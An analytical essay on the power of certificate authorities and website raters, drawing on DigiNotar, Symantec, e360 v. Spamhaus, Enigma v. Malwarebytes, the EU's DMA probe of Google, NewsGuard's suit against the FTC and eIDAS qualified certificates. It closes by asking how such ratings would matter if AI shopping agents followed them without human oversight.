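When a browser rejects a certificate authority, websites whose owners did nothing wrong stop working until new certificates are installed. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned owners that their sites would break in Chrome and other major browsers if they did not act. Some had to replace their certificates twice, because certificates issued by Symantec's old system up to December 2017 were accepted only until October 2018.

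DigiNotar was small enough for browser makers to remove within days, but removing it still caused problems because it issued certificates for Dutch government services. Mozilla at first exempted these certificates at the government's request, then withdrew the exemption a few days later, after the government had audited DigiNotar and no longer considered them safe. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, eight days after the company's bankruptcy. The Dutch tax administration kept using some others even longer, with extra security measures.

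Exposure does not always ruin a certifier, although the bribery example assumed that it does. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month of exposure, but Symantec sold its certificate business and TRUSTe continued to certify websites.

Agent developers could copy Google's treatment of Entrust to limit the harm to honest shops when they remove a certifier. If they learn that a certifier stopped checking shops properly in January, they could refuse seals issued since then but accept older ones until they expire, which would give honest shops time to find another certifier. An independent log would have to record each seal's issue date, because the certifier could otherwise backdate new seals. This approach also requires the older seals to be sound. If nobody can tell which seals are false, as happened with DigiNotar's certificates, developers have to reject them all at once, and honest shops lose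 their agent customers until another certifier has checked them.

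## Legal disputes over the power to rate websites

A business that loses customers because of a bad rating can complain to the rater, sue it or ask a regulator to intervene. Governments have also investigated raters and made rules about whose ratings browsers must show. The main disputes have concerned email, security software, search results, news and browser certificates. None involved AI agents, but they show which remedies exist and how slowly some of them work.

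### An email marketer against Spamhaus

Spamhaus, a British non-profit, publishes lists of spammers that internet providers can use to decide which emails to refuse. In December 2003 it listed e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, on a register meant for senders that at least three providers had thrown off their networks. The company said that no provider had ever excluded it and that it stayed on the register even after telling Spamhaus about the mistake, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007).

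e360 sued for defamation and for interference with its contracts. Spamhaus first contested the case, then told the court it would no longer defend itself. In September 2006 the judge therefore entered a default judgment, a ruling against a party that does not fight the case. The judge awarded e360 $11,715,000, the full loss that its owner had claimed in a sworn statement. Spamhaus also had to stop listing e360 unless it had clear and convincing evidence that the company had broken US law.

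e360 soon complained that Spamhaus was ignoring the order and asked the court to have its domain name suspended. The judge refused. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (2006), the judge explained that a suspension would stop all of Spamhaus's lawful activities at that address as well. It could also have cut off providers that fetched the lists from there. Agents that depend on one rater's server would face the same danger, especially if their software treats no reply as approval.

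In 2007 the appeals court upheld the default but cancelled the award and the order. The default had established only that the original listing was false, so Spamhaus could list e360 again if it found new evidence. The court also saw no basis for replacing Spamhaus's own definition of a spammer with a test based on US law. This limit is sensible, because otherwise a company that won one case against a rater could misbehave without being listed again.

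e360 then had to prove its losses. Its claim rose to $135 million, fell to $122 million just before the trial and ended at $30 million in the closing argument. The trial judge believed only that e360 had lost three customers, who together paid about $27,000 a month, and awarded one month's payments plus two dollars. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), the judges reduced this to three dollars, because e360 had shown its lost revenue but not its lost profit. Almost eight years had passed since the listing, and e360 had gone out of business.

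Spamhaus (2011) announced the result as a victory. But because of the default, no court examined whether the listing had been correct, so the case offers little guidance on when a blocklist entry is unlawful. It better illustrates how hard it is to prove what a listing cost. Spamhaus did not block email itself. It offered its list free online and did not record who used it, so its staff probably could not have said how many of e360's messages the list had stopped.

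A shop that agents avoid would have difficulty proving its losses unless the rater kept a log of lookups. Suppose agents looked up the shop 40,000 times in the month after a false listing, and 2 percent of lookups had previously led to an order with a profit of $15. The shop could then claim a loss of about $12,000. But the rater could also use the log to see where people's agents shop. Keeping no log would protect users' privacy but make losses from the rater's mistakes harder to prove.

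### A security company against a competitor

Unlike Spamhaus and e360, Malwarebytes and Enigma Software are competitors. Both sell programs that protect computers, and Malwarebytes labeled Enigma's products "malicious", "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". A rater may gain customers when it wrongly gives a rival's product such a label.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields companies from many lawsuits over tools that let users block material the company considers objectionable. In 2019, in an earlier round of Enigma's lawsuit, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that this shield does not cover blocking a competitor for anticompetitive reasons. The court had to assume at that stage that Enigma's allegations were true, so it did not find that Malwarebytes had such a motive.

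The trial court then dismissed the case on another ground, that the labels were opinions and so could not be false advertising. In *Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit partly reversed the dismissal, with one judge dissenting, and sent the case back. As Tushnet (2023) summarises the decision in *The fact/opinion divide*, a security company that calls a rival's program "malicious" or a "threat" can be making a false statement of fact, but "potentially unwanted program" is too subjective to sue over. The court let Enigma continue its lawsuit but did not decide whether any of the labels was false.

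The majority reasoned that Enigma's products either contained malicious files or did not. Goldman objects in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* that threats lie on a spectrum. The objection is fair, since many programs are neither plainly harmful nor plainly safe. If every borderline label could lead to an expensive trial, a small security company might not flag doubtful programs. But if labels could never lead to a trial, a dominant security company could drive a rival off its customers' computers.

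The distinction also gives raters a reason to use vague labels. A person who reads "potentially unwanted" may decide to install the program anyway, but an agent told to avoid everything on the list would treat both labels alike. The rater could cause the same loss by using the label that is harder to challenge. Chrome's softer "suspicious" warning could have the same effect.

A rater's praise for its own business may be even harder to challenge. Tushnet observes that courts seem more willing to treat a company's criticism of its rivals as factual than its praise of itself. A rater that owned a shop could give that shop a "top pick" badge without mentioning competitors. The ACES experiment showed that an unexplained badge can shift many sales between similar products.

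### Publishers against Google's spam policy

Google's "site reputation abuse" policy concerns websites that let others publish content under the site's good reputation. For example, a newspaper might let a coupon company run a section on its domain, where the coupons may rank higher in Google's results than they would on the company's own site. Google calls this "parasite SEO" (SEO is search engine optimisation, or getting pages to rank well) and demotes pages it considers abusive.

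Publishers say Google's anti-spam policy takes away income they earn honestly. According to The Current, an advertising trade publication, the German media company ActMeraki complained in April 2025 that the policy was hurting revenue, and other European publishers had similar concerns. On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into the policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large platforms. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's concern that the policy affects a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites".

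Google replied that the policy protects smaller sites, which would otherwise rank below competitors that use deceptive tactics. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Land, it warned that the investigation "risks rewarding bad actors" and making search results worse.

Both sides could be right about the same page. The coupons may be genuine and the newspaper may need the money, yet the page may rank well only because of the newspaper's reputation. A fraudster who buys an expired domain similarly benefits from somebody else's record. A rater that gives each domain one score must either let the coupon company share the newspaper's good score or mark down the newspaper's own articles too. Separate scores for each section would be fairer, but the rater would have to decide who each section belongs to.

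GRC Report's *EU Opens DMA Investigation into Google Over Demotion of News Publishers* identifies the two duties the Commission is examining as Articles 6(12) and 6(5) of the DMA. Article 6(12) requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to the search engine. Article 6(5) forbids a platform from ranking its own services above similar ones from other companies, and requires fair conditions for ranking in general. Google competes with publishers for advertising money, so it could profit from the policy even if it wrote the policy only to fight spam.

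When the Commission opened the case, it aimed to finish within 12 months, by mid-November 2026. Opening an investigation does not mean that Google broke the law. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

A regulator can examine a rater's whole policy, whereas the judges in the Spamhaus case dealt with one company's listing. But the DMA applies only to large platforms the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, as it did with Google Search in September 2023, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025). If several AI companies used a small company's scores, that company could greatly influence shops and still fall outside the DMA.

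### The US government against NewsGuard

NewsGuard, which also licenses its news site scores to AI companies, has had to defend itself against the FTC. In May 2025 the agency demanded records about NewsGuard's ratings as part of an investigation into whether advertisers had jointly boycotted certain websites. The FTC had earlier accused ControlScan and TRUSTe of misleading the public.

NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026 over the agency's investigation into alleged advertising boycotts. The company claimed that the investigation was retaliation for ratings the government disliked and violated its right to free speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026). The FTC accuses NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In court, the agency described the investigation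 as an antitrust matter about collusion in digital advertising. It argued that NewsGuard could not show retaliation and had misrepresented remarks by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, according to Foretek's *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (2026).

The FTC's theory has some basis in principle, because antitrust law may apply when competing advertisers agree to avoid the same sites rather than each deciding independently to follow a rating. AI companies could face the same question if they agreed to use a common rater. NewsGuard objects that an agency can use such a theory as a pretext, because answering a broad demand for documents is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong.

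The lawsuit also concerns NewsGuard's customers. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the company asked the court to block a condition the FTC had attached to the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and IPG. NewsGuard says this condition prevents the merged group from using its ratings. A government can therefore reduce a rater's business through the conditions it sets on a large customer's merger, without banning any ratings.

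The FTC later withdrew its demand for documents because of a settlement. NewsGuard told the court that the withdrawal made its harm worse, but Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the FTC while the case continued. According to an attorney for NewsGuard quoted by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the judge said that the company had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling did not decide whether the FTC had retaliated, and NewsGuard may request an injunction again. NewsGuard appealed immediately, and on 30 June 2026 it asked the appeals court to reverse the refusal, arguing that the investigation restricts its speech by burdening it financially, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026).

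Media Matters, a liberal group that criticises conservative media, had more success against a similar FTC demand. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked that investigation while the group's lawsuit continued, and wrote that the case showed "a straightforward First Amendment violation", as Media Matters (2025) reports. An appeals court kept the block in place that October. Courts can therefore protect publishers of unwelcome judgements from government pressure, but protection is not automatic and a small rater may not be able to afford the lawsuit.

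R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, a commentary that favours NewsGuard, relies on the Supreme Court's Vullo ruling, which bars officials from using their regulatory power to coerce other companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. The ruling would help a website rater if a government pressed AI companies to stop using its ratings. But the rater would have to prove that officials made a threat, which is difficult if the AI companies say they changed raters for business reasons.

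### State-approved certificates in European browsers

The European Union took a different approach by giving certifiers approved by its member states a guaranteed place in browsers. The 2014 eIDAS regulation created qualified website authentication certificates, which link a website to the person or organisation behind it. A member state must approve and supervise the companies that issue them.

Few websites used the qualified certificates. Browsers did not have to display them, and by 2020 all the major browsers had also removed the special marks they once gave to EV certificates, which likewise identify a site's owner. In 2021 the Commission proposed to require browsers to recognise the qualified certificates and show the owner's identity. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument that followed, including an open letter signed by more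 than 500 scientists after a draft leaked in 2023.

Critics feared that governments would decide which certificate authorities browsers must trust. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that browsers set security standards for authorities so that they can reject unsafe ones. If a browser had to accept an authority as insecure as DigiNotar for encrypted connections, an intruder could again impersonate Google. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) warned that the draft was ambiguous and that browsers' requirements were in some respects stricter than the EU's. Supporters replied that the critics were spreading disinformation and that users deserved to know who was behind a website.

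The final law, which the European Union adopted in 2024, separates the website owner's identity from the encrypted connection more clearly than critics had feared. Browser makers must recognise the certificates and display the identity in a user-friendly way. Small companies are exempt for their first five years as browser makers. According to the law's introduction, browser makers may still choose how they secure connections and check domains. In a statement printed with the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), the Commission said that browsers have to support the certificates only for displaying identity. Such statements help people interpret the law but carry less weight than its articles.

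A qualified certificate can be used in two ways. It can both secure the connection and identify the website's owner, in which case its issuer needs approval from both the browser maker and a member state. Alternatively, an ordinary certificate can secure the connection while a separate qualified certificate identifies the owner. The second arrangement lets browser makers keep control of encryption while states decide who may certify identity.

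A browser maker may act against qualified certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must then notify in writing the Commission, the national supervisory body, the certificate's issuer and the website owner who holds it. The supervisory body investigates and, if it decides that the certificate should keep its status, asks the browser maker to end the measures.

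A break-in like DigiNotar's would clearly justify action under these rules. It is less clear that they would have allowed browser makers to reject Entrust's identity statements, since Google acted against Entrust over a long pattern of mistakes, without a known break-in. In 2025 Google also withdrew Chrome's default trust from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, a Hungarian authority, because it doubted their reliability. On a plain reading of the new law, Chrome could for such reasons refuse to let an authority secure connections and still have to display the identities that authority had certified.

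The technical standards for the scheme, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), will apply from 6 January 2027. Firefox has supported the certificates since version 153, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Mozilla turned them on by default for computers but not for Android phones, according to its *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. Dikshit and colleagues conclude that many of the predicted risks and benefits still depend on how browser makers and authorities carry out the law.

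Like an EV certificate, a qualified certificate identifies a shop's owner but does not show that the shop is honest. Dikshit and colleagues explain that the strictest type of qualified certificate resembles an EV certificate, while the weakest may involve less checking than an ordinary business certificate. An agent that gave every qualified certificate the same high grade would overestimate some sites.

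### Notice, reasons, appeal and choice

These disputes involve several kinds of power. Spamhaus could get a company's messages blocked. If their opponents are right, Malwarebytes and Google could use a rating to their own advantage. The US government pressured a rater and its customers, and the EU required browsers to display the judgements of certifiers approved by its member states. Some of those affected had more protection than others.

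Only the eIDAS law specifies whom a rater must notify. If Firefox stops accepting a shop's qualified certificate because of a suspected breach, Mozilla must notify the shop in writing without undue delay. No court required Spamhaus to warn companies before it listed them.

e360 asked Spamhaus to name the people who had decided to list it. The court rejected the request because the time for new questions had passed. The appeals judges added that the answer mainly concerned liability, which the default judgment had already settled. A company would have a better chance of correcting a mistake if the rater had to give its evidence when it listed the company.

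Under the eIDAS law, disputes go to a supervisory body outside the browser maker, but that body also oversees the certificate's issuer and may not want to admit that its supervision failed. Courts are more independent but too slow for most shops. An outside reviewer who had to decide within a few days would help an honest shop more than an eight-year lawsuit, if the reviewer did not depend on the rater for money.

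**Choice of rater.** An internet provider that found Spamhaus too strict could use another list. This gave Spamhaus a reason to be accurate, but the provider made that choice, not e360 or the intended recipients of its emails. Publishers cannot easily replace Google Search, which is why the DMA imposes duties on it. Governments can also limit the choice. If NewsGuard is right, the merger condition stops a large customer from choosing NewsGuard. European browser makers cannot refuse a state-approved certifier just because they prefer another.

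### If agents obeyed ratings without a person watching

What follows is inference, since no court or regulator in these disputes considered an agent that obeys a rating by itself.

Responsibility for a shop's loss would be harder to assign if an AI company built a list into its agent. The judges in the e360 case pointed out that Spamhaus only published a list and that internet providers did the blocking. With an agent, the user would make no decision about the site and might never learn that the agent had skipped it. A court would have to decide whether the rater, the AI company or both had caused the loss. Section 230 might protect the AI company as the maker of a blocking tool, but this protection would be weaker if the company favoured its own shop or a partner's.

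Ranking a website lower could also do almost as much damage as blocking it. People can scroll past the first results, but many agents in the simulated markets took the first offer they received. A publisher or shop that Google moved from second place to twentieth might therefore lose nearly all its agent customers while still appearing in the search results. Regulators would have to treat some demotions as seriously as exclusions.

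EU law requires browser makers to show the user the name of a website's owner, but this display would lose much of its purpose when an agent shops alone, because nobody reads it. The certificate could still help if the software passed the owner's name to the agent as data and the agent compared it with the company the user wanted to buy from.

Government pressure could become more effective because officials would have fewer companies to persuade. NewsGuard sells to many advertisers, but a rater whose scores reached the public through three or four popular agents would depend on the companies that made those agents. An official could attach a condition to a merger approval or a government contract and so influence which websites millions of people's agents avoid. The Vullo ruling suggests that courts could forbid this, but somebody would first have to notice that the agents' behaviour had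 changed.

False blocks would also do more harm if agents shared a rater, since each mistake could make an honest shop lose all its agent customers at once. Shops would have more reason to sue, and the rater would have more reason to settle with large companies that could afford a long case. Small shops would gain more from automatic notice. When an agent skips a shop because of a rating, it could send the shop a short message with the rater's name, the date of the rating and how to contest it, without identifying the customer. Fraudsters would get the same message and learn that they needed a new domain, so a rater might delay it for sites where it had strong evidence of fraud.
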